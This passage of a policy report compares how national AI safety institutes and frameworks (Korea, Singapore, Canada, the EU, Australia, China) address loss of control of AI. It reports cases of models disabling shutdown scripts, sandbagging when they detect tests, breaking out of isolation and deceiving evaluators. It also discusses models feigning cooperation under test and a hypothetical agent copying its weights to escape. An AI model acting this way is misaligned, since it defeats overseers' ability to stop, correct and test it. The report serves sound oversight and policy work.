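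Japan's founding paper has nothing comparable, and few governments have given the subject such prominence. However, the examples are different kinds of thing. Replication is something a system might do, while superintelligence is a level of ability that a system could reach and still obey people. An AI weapon that hits the target its commander chose is under control, however dangerous it is. An evaluator could use this list to build a test for replication, but would have trouble knowing what to measure for superintelligence or AI weapons.

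Korea AISI's web page *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes the institute's purpose in more general terms, as evaluating the risks of AI models and systems and researching ways to prevent and reduce them. The institute also aims to make Korean AI companies more competitive and help them expand abroad. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, argued in a report carried by ZUM News that companies needed to deal with regulation and certification from the research stage, so that differing foreign rules would not hold them back later. A company that wants to sell an AI product in Europe has a clear reason to want help with bias or privacy testing, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether the product might one day resist being switched off.

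It is hard to find out how much testing for loss of control has followed. In January 2025, Kim told The Asia Business Daily that the institute would not disclose its evaluation results. He said that institutes used different criteria and tools, and he saw international standards as an important task for the future. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the institute has tested for replication, the most testable of the three examples from the launch. The results can still help the developers who receive them, and companies may cooperate more readily if their scores stay private.

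More is known about the institute's work on describing risks. It has been developing an AI Risk Map, which it has discussed since July 2025 with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. A Korean delegation took the work to Washington that November and proposed that the two organisations jointly map AI risks to national security. IST presented the collaboration partly as a response to concern about "diminishing human control of autonomous systems". A map like this can show where tests are needed, but it doesn't measure whether a particular model is dangerous.

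Ministers have also connected the institute with more autonomous AI. In October 2025 the science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, visited it to discuss safety technology and policy. The Asia Business Daily attributed the meeting to a rise in deepfake crimes and to worry about unpredictable harm from AI agents and artificial general intelligence. The government was then planning a national AI safety programme. The institute probably had more reason to spend time on deepfakes, which were already hurting people.

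That time is scarce. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reports that the institute had only six people doing technical evaluations in September 2026. The following month it held its first joint technical workshop with the Japanese institute, a two-day meeting of 30 people. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Korean side presented its red-teaming of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Testers might, for example, look for a picture and a sentence that are harmless separately but harmful together. Such testing is mostly relevant to misuse rather than loss of control.

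South Korea has gone further than Britain in giving its institute a legal basis. According to the OECD, the AI Basic Act provides for an AI safety institute, a national AI committee and a master plan. Parliament passed the Act a month after the institute's launch, and it took effect in January 2026. This makes it harder for a minister to abolish the institute quietly. The science minister, who also oversees the institute, can enforce the Act, according to DLA Piper's legal guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. An evaluator who found a model getting round its controls would therefore report to the ministry that could act on the finding. This route is shorter than in most countries, but the evaluators can't order anything themselves.

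### Singapore's agenda, guidance and joint tests

In May 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. Its programme covered testing, safer model design, content authenticity and governance, with no separate area for loss of control.

Loss of control has a much clearer place in the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. Researchers from universities, companies and governments, including Americans and Chinese, looked for safety problems that rivals would all benefit from solving. The first edition divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It used "control" in the broad engineering sense of keeping a system's behaviour on course. The 2026 edition has a section specifically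 on assessing the risk of loss of control. However, the Consensus doesn't commit anyone to doing the research, and it isn't the Singaporean institute's own work plan.

Singapore's guidance on agents comes from a different body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital industry. In January 2026 it published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents. The framework advises them to limit what an agent can reach before deployment, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and keep monitoring the agent afterwards. It also deals with automation bias among the people who give those approvals. Japan AISI recommends the framework to Japanese companies, and had already drawn on two earlier Singaporean documents for its own guide.

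The institute has made its most important contribution to testing through joint exercises with other members of the international network. The third, in 2025, was about agents, and nine members took part: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Singapore led the testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the testing on cybersecurity. The testers gave several models tasks from public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and did not set out to rank the models.

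That was a sensible choice, because an agent's final result can be misleading. Suppose a tester tells an agent to pay a fraudulent invoice and the money never leaves the account. The agent may have recognised the fraud and refused, or it may have tried to pay and filled in the form incorrectly. The tester has to read the record of each step to know which happened.

All three subjects are relevant to loss of control, but none is loss of control itself. The testers did not design the exercise to find out whether an agent would work against its operator without being told to.

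### Control as one quality among several

The three governments treat control as one part of trustworthy AI for broadly the same reason. They want businesses and the public to use AI widely, and they see safety as a condition for that. The Japanese institute states in its evaluation guide that it does not intend to restrict the development or use of AI. The guide is written both for companies that develop AI and for companies that build another developer's model into a product or service. A company that cannot retrain the model it uses can still limit the model's permissions, keep logs and make sure that someone can stop it.

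These measures help whether a problem comes from a bug, an attacker or a misaligned model, so a company can prepare for misaligned models without believing in them. A single checklist also makes people who would never read a paper on scheming AI more likely to give control some attention. Passive loss of control, which laboratory tests mostly miss, happens in the offices and factories that the Japanese and Singaporean guidance is written for.

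The approach works less well when the system itself is the problem. Fairness tests and tests of the stop button both rely on the system behaving in much the same way afterwards as it did during the test. That is usually a reasonable assumption for fairness, but a model with the goal of avoiding being stopped would have a reason to cooperate during the test and resist later. Tests for sandbagging and other deception need specialists and access to unreleased models, so a logistics company that has carefully followed the Japanese guide will not have run them and has to hope that the developer or an institute abroad did.

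The Japanese framework also has no measure of whether people would still be able to step in. In the good version of the warehouse story, Company C's managers are so reassured that they give the AI more autonomy and leave the warehouse unstaffed at night. The institute hopes for this outcome, and it may well be safe for years. But the better the containment works, the less practice people get at stepping in.

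## Loss of control in the Canadian, European and Australian institutes

The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate companies' most capable models even if the companies don't volunteer them, and it has budgeted €1.8 million for outside help in assessing loss of control. Canada's institute includes a version of the risk among its aims but mainly funds university research. France set up its institute for national security and public trust. Australia was still establishing its own when it signed an agreement with Britain in May 2026.

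### Canada's stated aims

Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives three examples of risk, all of them misuse: disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference.

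The institute's own account of its aims comes closer to loss of control. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants governments to be able to understand and act on the risks of advanced AI, including fraud, impersonation, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". Hindering oversight is a fairly low threshold. An agent that switches off its logs hinders oversight even if an engineer can still stop it, and so does a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. The wording also requires no deception, unlike the phrase about evading control in Biden's executive order.

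The Canadian institute has an office in the innovation department and two streams of research. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs one stream, which consists of projects that ministers ask for, on subjects such as cybersecurity, and joint tests with institutes abroad. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), an independent research funder, runs the other and received $27 million to support academics. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists the CIFAR programme's subjects, including bias, deepfakes, cyber-attacks, unreliable answers and "malfunctions, such as the loss of human control and oversight" as AI becomes more autonomous.

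Calling loss of control a malfunction makes it sound like an ordinary engineering problem, which a researcher can work on without believing that AI systems have hostile aims. The label probably comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which also lists loss of control under malfunctions. Lowey (2025) writes in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, used that report to choose their first topics.

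Papernot and Régis decided to begin with known and emerging risks and leave aside, at least at first, the possibility that much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. They saw safety as a condition for getting Canadians to use AI. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," Régis said. This choice allowed work on agents that escape their operators' control, an emerging risk by 2025, but little on the catastrophic cases that worried Bengio. He had welcomed the institute at its launch and called for "robust safety guarantees" for frontier models.

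Canada had also planned a law. At the launch, ministers presented the institute alongside a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. The institute has no regulatory authority of its own.

### The projects Canada funded

In June 2025 CIFAR awarded ten one-year Catalyst Grants of $100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In February 2026 it added four projects as Canada's part in the British institute's Alignment Project. The table lists the eight projects most relevant to alignment or control.

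| Lead researchers | Grant | What they set out to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Catalyst | Train AI to find the hidden reasons behind a model's output, as a basis for monitoring agents |
| Gillian Hadfield | Catalyst | Use debate between AI agents to improve how they reason about social norms |
| Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo | Catalyst | Give software engineers more insight into AI coding tools and more control over them |
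| Sheila McIlraith | Catalyst | Turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules for agents that people can read |
| Alán Aspuru-Guzik | Catalyst | Build oversight for self-driving chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box |
| Zhijing Jin | Alignment Project | Use game theory to prove limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together |
| Linglong Kong | Alignment Project | Find out when further training can correct a model that resists correction |
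| Bei Jiang | Alignment Project | Estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect |

Cheung and Guo's project is unusual because it addresses the passive kind of loss of control. A programmer who accepts hundreds of lines of AI-written code a day may stop reading them, like the caseworkers who approve an AI system's rulings unread. Cheung and Guo planned to interview engineers, design interfaces with them and test the results. Few of the institutes' laboratory tests could detect this kind of loss of control, because they examine the model rather than the person using it.

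Kong's question concerns the basic AI safety assumption that developers can retrain a model if it turns out to be misaligned. If the model learns only to hide its misaligned behaviour, developers can no longer correct it and may not know this. According to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Kong's statistical framework is meant to establish whether developers can trust corrective training as a safeguard or need something more fundamental.

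If a model undermines its operator once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once. A popular model might do that many jobs in a day. Jiang proposes to estimate the chance of such rare failures from much smaller samples by applying existing statistical methods to language models. The methods may work less well on a model that can recognise a test, since its failures in the sample might not resemble its failures in use.

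The sums are small. Each of the Alignment Project grants is worth $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Canada's contribution of $1 million would therefore pay for one year of all four projects and a second year of two of them. (The fourth project, by the physicist Yonatan Kahn, uses simulated particle-physics data to study how models learn, and has a less direct link to control.)

Control and alignment also received a modest share of the programme's own money. CIFAR spent $2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025, and about a fifth of that, $500,000, went to the five Catalyst Grants in the table. This is a generous count because it includes the chemistry laboratories. All ten Catalyst Grants totalled $1 million, so the other $1.4 million appears to have gone to two larger networks, one on AI-generated evidence in courts and one on linguistic inequality. CIFAR later funded another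 eight Catalyst projects, all on societal impacts such as Indigenous data sovereignty and protecting democratic debate from persuasive AI.

### Trust, adoption and the events of 2026

In June 2026, the Canadian government argued that AI safety would help the country move faster, because people won't adopt a technology they think is dangerous. Its strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, set a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The strategy identified distrust as a major obstacle. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and half of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity.

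This is a sensible argument for having a safety institute, but a poor guide to what it should study. Trust can rise even when risk hasn't fallen, for instance because nothing has gone wrong yet. And if the aim is to address public worry, loss of control deserves more than a fifth of the research money, since it is one of the more obvious ways AI could threaten humanity.

McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that the strategy included another $50 million for the institute. This equals its original five-year budget. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also promised to expand the institute's ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". That could be a considerable change for a body that had mostly funded other people's research. Openness would also distinguish it from the South Korean institute, whose director said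 it would keep its results private.

At a conference in Montreal in September, an interviewer asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whether AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he replied, and pointed to the institute's new funding. The same day he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, to develop AI that is safe by design, according to paNOW's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Even a third of that would be double the institute's original budget. Canada is thus putting much more money into one approach to misaligned AI than into the institute, whose aims mention the problem.

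Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, was on the same panel and argued for work grounded in "the technology as it exists today". He objected to putting a number on the risk of human extinction, because the public may mistake such guesses for measurements. He also accused the largest American companies of seeking rules that would keep competitors out. Gomez is right about the numbers, but an institute doesn't need one to test whether a model can get out of a sandbox. Cohere also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its larger rivals.

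Five days later the prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a statement launched at the UN General Assembly. Carney had also proposed an international "technology stability board", modelled on the body that coordinates financial regulators. On 13 October Canada and Britain renewed their partnership, first agreed in May 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) commits the two institutes to regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and test methods. They will explore lending each other staff and coordinating evaluations, and will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They could use this channel to share details of a control incident that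 a company would not want to publish.

### Why the EU's regulator is also its institute

The EU did not set up a separate testing institute. Under its AI Act, the Commission supervises the companies that supply general-purpose models, which it can hardly do without examining the models. The Commission's AI Office therefore needs much the same skills as the British institute, and it represents the EU in the international network. It monitors compliance under Article 89 and evaluates models under Article 92. Article 93 lets the Commission demand changes to a model or limits on its availability.

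The EU AI Act addresses loss of control in Recital 110, part of the preamble that explains the law's purpose. Legislators wrote there that international approaches had identified a need to attend to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", alongside intentional misuse. They also listed models that copy themselves or train other models as a risk. They attributed the concern about control to others, which let them include it without settling how likely it was.

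A recital creates no duty on its own, but it helps to interpret the articles that do. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, and Recital 110 describes what those risks include. The phrase in Biden's order had less force, because the order required companies to give the government information about their training and tests but not to reduce the risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess.

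### The AI Office's contract on loss of control

The AI Office has hired outside help with its evaluations. A Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The British institute, by comparison, has over 100 technical staff.

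The Commission offered €9.08 million for technical assistance in 2025. The EU AI Act Newsletter describes six separate contracts, or lots. Five each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software to test AI agents, which is also relevant to loss of control because a system that escapes has to take actions as well as write text.

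The EU funding lot for loss of control was worth €1.8 million, the same as the lot for CBRN weapons and slightly less than the €2 million for cyber offence, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes the lot's subject as AI systems that become too autonomous, too deceptive, or too hard to control or align with human values. The American institute's mission, by contrast, names weapons and hacking but not loss of control.

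In the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the tender notice, officials linked the contracts directly to the Office's enforcement work. The tasks, which AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act* reproduces in part, follow a sequence. An invented case shows how it might work for loss of control:

1. **Model the risk.** At a workshop, the contractor and the Office describe how harm could happen. For example, an agent that maintains a software company's servers copies its own weights to a rented machine and keeps running there.
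2. **Set a threshold.** They decide what result would be a cause for concern, perhaps an agent completing the whole sequence in one attempt out of 100.
3. **Build the test.** The contractor makes a mock company network with a route out. The Commission keeps the test private, since a developer that had seen it could train a model to pass.
4. **Fix the procedure.** A reference procedure and a reporting template mean that each company's model gets the same treatment.
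5. **Keep watch.** The contractor monitors the risk and tells the Office when it changes.

The second step is much harder for loss of control than for weapons. With a biological weapon, evaluators can compare what a novice achieves with and without the model, and experts can judge how dangerous the difference is. There is no natural comparison for an escaping agent. Even an escape rate of one in 100 would mean about 10,000 escapes for a company that runs a million such agents, if the test were realistic and nothing else stopped them.

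A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the weapons lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will give the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio, which is to write the biological tests, already had a contract with the American institute for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing contractors makes it easier for governments to compare results, but it may also lead them to miss the same risks.

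### France and Germany

France inaugurated the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, just before it hosted the AI summit in Paris. INESIA brings together four existing organisations: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science research institute; PEReN, which gives regulators technical help with digital platforms; and LNE, the national testing laboratory. LNE (2025) describes INESIA's purpose as ensuring national security in AI and fostering the public trust needed for wide adoption. This stated purpose does not explicitly include loss of control, though national security could cover it, as it does in Britain.

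The four members would probably start from their existing expertise. LNE, for example, had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, in areas such as language processing, image processing and robotics. This experience is more useful for finding out whether a product does what its maker promises than for deciding whether a model is behaving well because it has detected that it is being tested. INESIA could get some expertise in the second task from abroad, and France took part in the international network's joint exercise on testing agents.

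French ministers have been wary of the wider debate. In September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, the finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that slowing down would serve those companies' interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies would keep their lead if everyone slowed down, but it doesn't bear on whether the risk is real. On the same day, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would invite the main companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace development. She also wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluation and early warning.

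Germany is investing with Canada in LawZero, which is trying to develop a different kind of AI. If it succeeds, institutes would have less need to catch misbehaving agents, but the investment does not help test the models that companies already sell.

### Australia's institute and its agreement with Britain

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The institute's job is to monitor, test and share information on emerging AI capabilities and risks, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. That mandate could include loss of control, but it doesn't commit the institute to any work on it.

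The institute began forming partnerships before it was fully running. In February 2026 it joined the Alignment Project. In March Australia and Canada agreed to exchange test methods and do joint research on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The Australian Government said then that it would establish the institute in the first half of the year. Its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) records that the government was still establishing the institute on 25 May, when ministers signed the agreement with Britain in Canberra.

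Under the agreement, the British and Australian institutes share information on emerging capabilities and risks and on the best ways to test AI systems, and they plan joint research into measuring and managing risks. The two governments emphasised different parts of the agreement. The UK Government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* stresses how fast AI's hacking abilities are advancing, and Narayan, who signed for Britain, singled out cybersecurity as an area that no country could handle alone. In the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, ministers spoke of the responsible development and use of "safe and trustworthy AI", which is closer to the Canadian argument about trust.

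The arrangement suits a new institute. Companies have little reason to give unreleased models to a body with few staff and no track record, but it can learn from British researchers who have tested such models for years. It can also contribute to alignment theory, which requires no access to the models. The drawback is that Australia will depend heavily on Britain's judgement about which risks to measure.

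In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the same UN statement as Carney. More than 20 leaders issued it. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) describes it as a call to keep AI under control and increase oversight. Both leaders had by then endorsed stronger language about control than their countries' institutes used to describe their own work.

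### Requiring evaluations and paying for research

The difference between the AI Office and the other bodies would matter most if a company refused to cooperate. For example, a new model might show signs of turning off its monitoring during long tasks, and the company might decline to let anyone examine it. The AI Office could insist on an evaluation, while the Canadian and Australian institutes could ask again, test whatever version the public can use, or fund a university to study the behaviour in an open model.

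That power has drawbacks. A regulator has to treat companies alike and defend its findings if one of them goes to court, so it needs agreed thresholds and repeatable tests. A research funder can pay for work on questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, which still include most questions about loss of control. Companies may also talk more freely to a body that can't penalise them.

The two kinds of body need each other's work. If the AI Office decided that a model must not undermine its operators more than once in a million runs, it would need something like Jiang's statistics to check whether a model met that limit. If a model failed, the Office might order the company to retrain it, and would then need to answer Kong's question of whether retraining had removed the behaviour or hidden it.

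## Loss of control in China's safety framework and safety association

China's fullest official account of losing control of AI comes from a standards committee, and a network of universities and laboratories represents the country in dealings with foreign safety institutes. The committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The first edition listed AI escaping human control last among 26 risks and treated it as a future concern. The third discusses it under all three classes of risk and cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down.

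### Three editions in three years

TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and involves research institutes and companies in drafting. It released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The national computer emergency response team organised the work on version 2.0 (15 September 2025), according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC among the drafters of version 3.0 (14 September 2026).

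| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the risk | Ethical risks of using AI | Derivative risks, plus a new governing principle | Inherent, application and derivative risks, plus the principle |
| What might happen | AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models also deceive testers, refuse instructions and break out of test environments |
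| Most relevant measures | Explainability, limits on what a service may do | Kill switches, version rollback | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response, an appendix on agents |
| Legal force | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. It puts "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" in the second group, under ethics, along with discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. The framework describes this risk in a single sentence, which says that AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans.

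The Chinese and English editions differ on how likely this is. In Chinese, the committee wrote 不排除, meaning that such a development could not be ruled out, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) translates it. In its own English edition, the committee wrote "there is a risk". This is a slightly firmer warning, since the Chinese phrase means only that the development is not impossible, but the translator may not have intended the difference. Britain's Government Office for Science had used nearly the same wording as the Chinese edition a year earlier.

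The sentence also mixes different kinds of events. An evaluator can test whether a model copies itself or obtains a server, as the British institute does, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness, which a system wouldn't need to get out of control.

Version 2.0 kept the scenario and added that it might begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. More importantly, it added a fifth governing principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trusted application, preventing loss of control"). This moved loss of control from the end of a list of risks to the opening statement of how China should govern AI. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary that the CAC later put on its website said the principle guards against threats to human survival and development.

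### What 失控 means

The word in that principle, 失控 (*shikong*), is ordinary Chinese for something getting out of hand, such as a car or a crowd. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature and proposed two dimensions. In one, a thing or a person stops working according to the rules or to what people want. In the other, people lose their ability to direct and manage it.

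A crashed trading program fits the first dimension but may not fit the second, because an engineer can switch it off. TC260 has used 失控 for both. In version 1.0, the English phrase "loss of control" appears in a passage on finance, energy and traffic, as one of the faults that improper use or an outside attack might cause. The committee tends to use a different expression, 脱离人类控制 ("escaping human control"), for the extreme case. Searching a Chinese document for 失控 will therefore turn up many passages unrelated to rogue AI.

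The word 安全 causes a similar problem because it covers both safety and security. The committee's English edition uses "safety" in the title and "development and security" in the first principle. Britain's change from a safety institute to a security institute would be hard to express in Chinese. The committee's translators also translate 衍生, the third class of risk, as "secondary" in one heading of version 3.0's English contents list and "derivative" in another.

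### From a future scenario to reported behaviour

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still lists the possibility of AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, meaning an effect of AI on society, the environment or ethics. But it also describes much of the same behaviour as a present problem under its other two classes of risk.

The inherent risks now include an entry called 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour departs from expectations"), in the same group as hallucinations and prompt injection. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry gives cases: models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse once they recognised a test, and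 models that broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores. The committee concluded that such behaviour challenges people's ability to operate and interrupt AI, and the effectiveness of safety tests.

The committee's list of application risks includes agents that start a cyber-attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. This is close to the American definition of a control incident, which came a month later, because no person has to intend the attack.

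The preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency (自加速态势) as models learn to improve themselves, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The committee also wants research towards shared international rules on catastrophic risks.

The new placement is probably more useful than the stronger language. A software engineer can do little about a future ethical risk, but can treat unauthorised access as a fault to find and fix. However, the evidence is second-hand. The committee attributes the cases in the first box to industry reports, without giving rates or naming models.

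### Countermeasures and legal force

The countermeasures in version 1.0 didn't match the risk. For ethical risks, the committee first recommended filtering training data and verifying outputs, which may help against discrimination but would hardly stop a system that tried to take control. Some of its general measures were more relevant, such as making AI more explainable and predictable and preventing services from going beyond a preset scope. It also advised users in critical sectors not to rely entirely on AI for decisions and to be ready to switch back to people or older systems after an accident, which is sensible advice against passive loss of control.

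Version 2.0 added kill switches. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, including version rollback, which lets a developer return to an earlier model if a new one misbehaves. In *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the new principles for grading risks among the main changes.

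In version 3.0, the committee grades a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A capable agent that helps to run a power grid would need much heavier measures than one that books restaurants for a few hundred people. The grading works less well for an unreleased model in a company's laboratory. Such a model has hardly any users and no role in the economy, so two of the three criteria would give it a low grade, even though the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. In its fifth principle, the committee now calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. The longest appendix is about managing the risks of agents.

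In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a testing system in which companies are meant to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to carry out spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails and urgently needed it.

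None of the three editions is a law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained on state television that version 3.0 is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick (标尺) when they supervise a company. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) carries the interview. A Chinese company that ignores the framework breaks no rule, but its managers would have to explain that decision if regulators inspected the company after an accident. The American guidance on control incidents is also voluntary, but no American regulator backs it in quite the same way.

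In May 2026 the committee also issued guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications. They create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*.

The CAC went a little further that month, when it issued guidelines on AI agents with other agencies. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and developers are to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions, though this protects people only if they use it.

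### Development and safety together

The Chinese government holds that development and safety advance together (发展和安全并重) under state direction. In the framework's statement of principles, AI innovation is the first priority (第一要务), while preventing and defusing risks is the starting point and ultimate goal. Officials regard these aims as compatible. They argue that unsafe AI would damage the economy it is supposed to strengthen, and that a country that fell behind in AI would also be less secure.

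The government writes rules and standards and monitors the results, companies are mainly responsible for safety from a system's design to its retirement, and industry bodies and the public provide oversight. Regulators also use sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a company may make mistakes with a new product without the usual consequences.

Wen said the balance shifts, with safety requirements rising or falling depending on how risky an innovation turns out to be. Wen added that innovation without safety does so much damage that it may not count as real innovation. This is much like the Canadian argument that people adopt what they trust, but Chinese officials put less weight on public opinion and more on the state's ability to steer.

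It is unclear what China should do if the two aims conflict. A regulator can adjust requirements as risks appear if they appear gradually and the damage is reversible. The sudden leap in intelligence described in version 2.0 would meet neither condition, and the principle of equal weight doesn't determine whether China should then slow down. American executives called for slower development in September 2026, partly because of such scenarios. When asked about this on television, Wen objected to the claim that China's lead in AI endangered American security but didn't address the pace of development.

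President Xi Jinping has endorsed human control of AI in almost the same words as the framework's fifth principle. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control".

### A network instead of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI development and safety research network". The English name puts safety before development and uses "association" instead of "network". Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

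In Paris, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, explained why China had chosen a network. She said that China already had plenty of institutes and that the word "network" emphasized collaboration. There was probably also a bureaucratic reason, since several ministries have a claim to AI policy and a new government institute would have had to belong to one of them. A network let the existing centres carry on as they were while giving foreigners a point of contact.

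The association's stated purpose is to represent China in dialogue and cooperation with safety institutes elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, also describes this as its main function, ahead of testing models. Besides Fu, its best-known figures abroad are Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads the Qi Zhi Institute.

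Such people have made the clearest statements on extreme risks under their own names. In March 2024, Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, and deceiving its developers. The statement committed only the scientists who signed it, not the government or the association formed later.

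Even the association's diplomatic role may not last. Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025, to replace the association as the country's main channel for AI safety work abroad. TC260 has since named the new body as a platform for international work in version 3.0 of the safety framework, which supports that prediction.

### What the members have tested

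The association has no laboratory, so the evidence comes from its members. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a set of evaluations in seven areas. Each area has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line can be deployed normally with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend its development or deployment.

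| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Cyber-attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models above the yellow line |
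| Biological and chemical risks | Researchers could not rule out that most models were above it |

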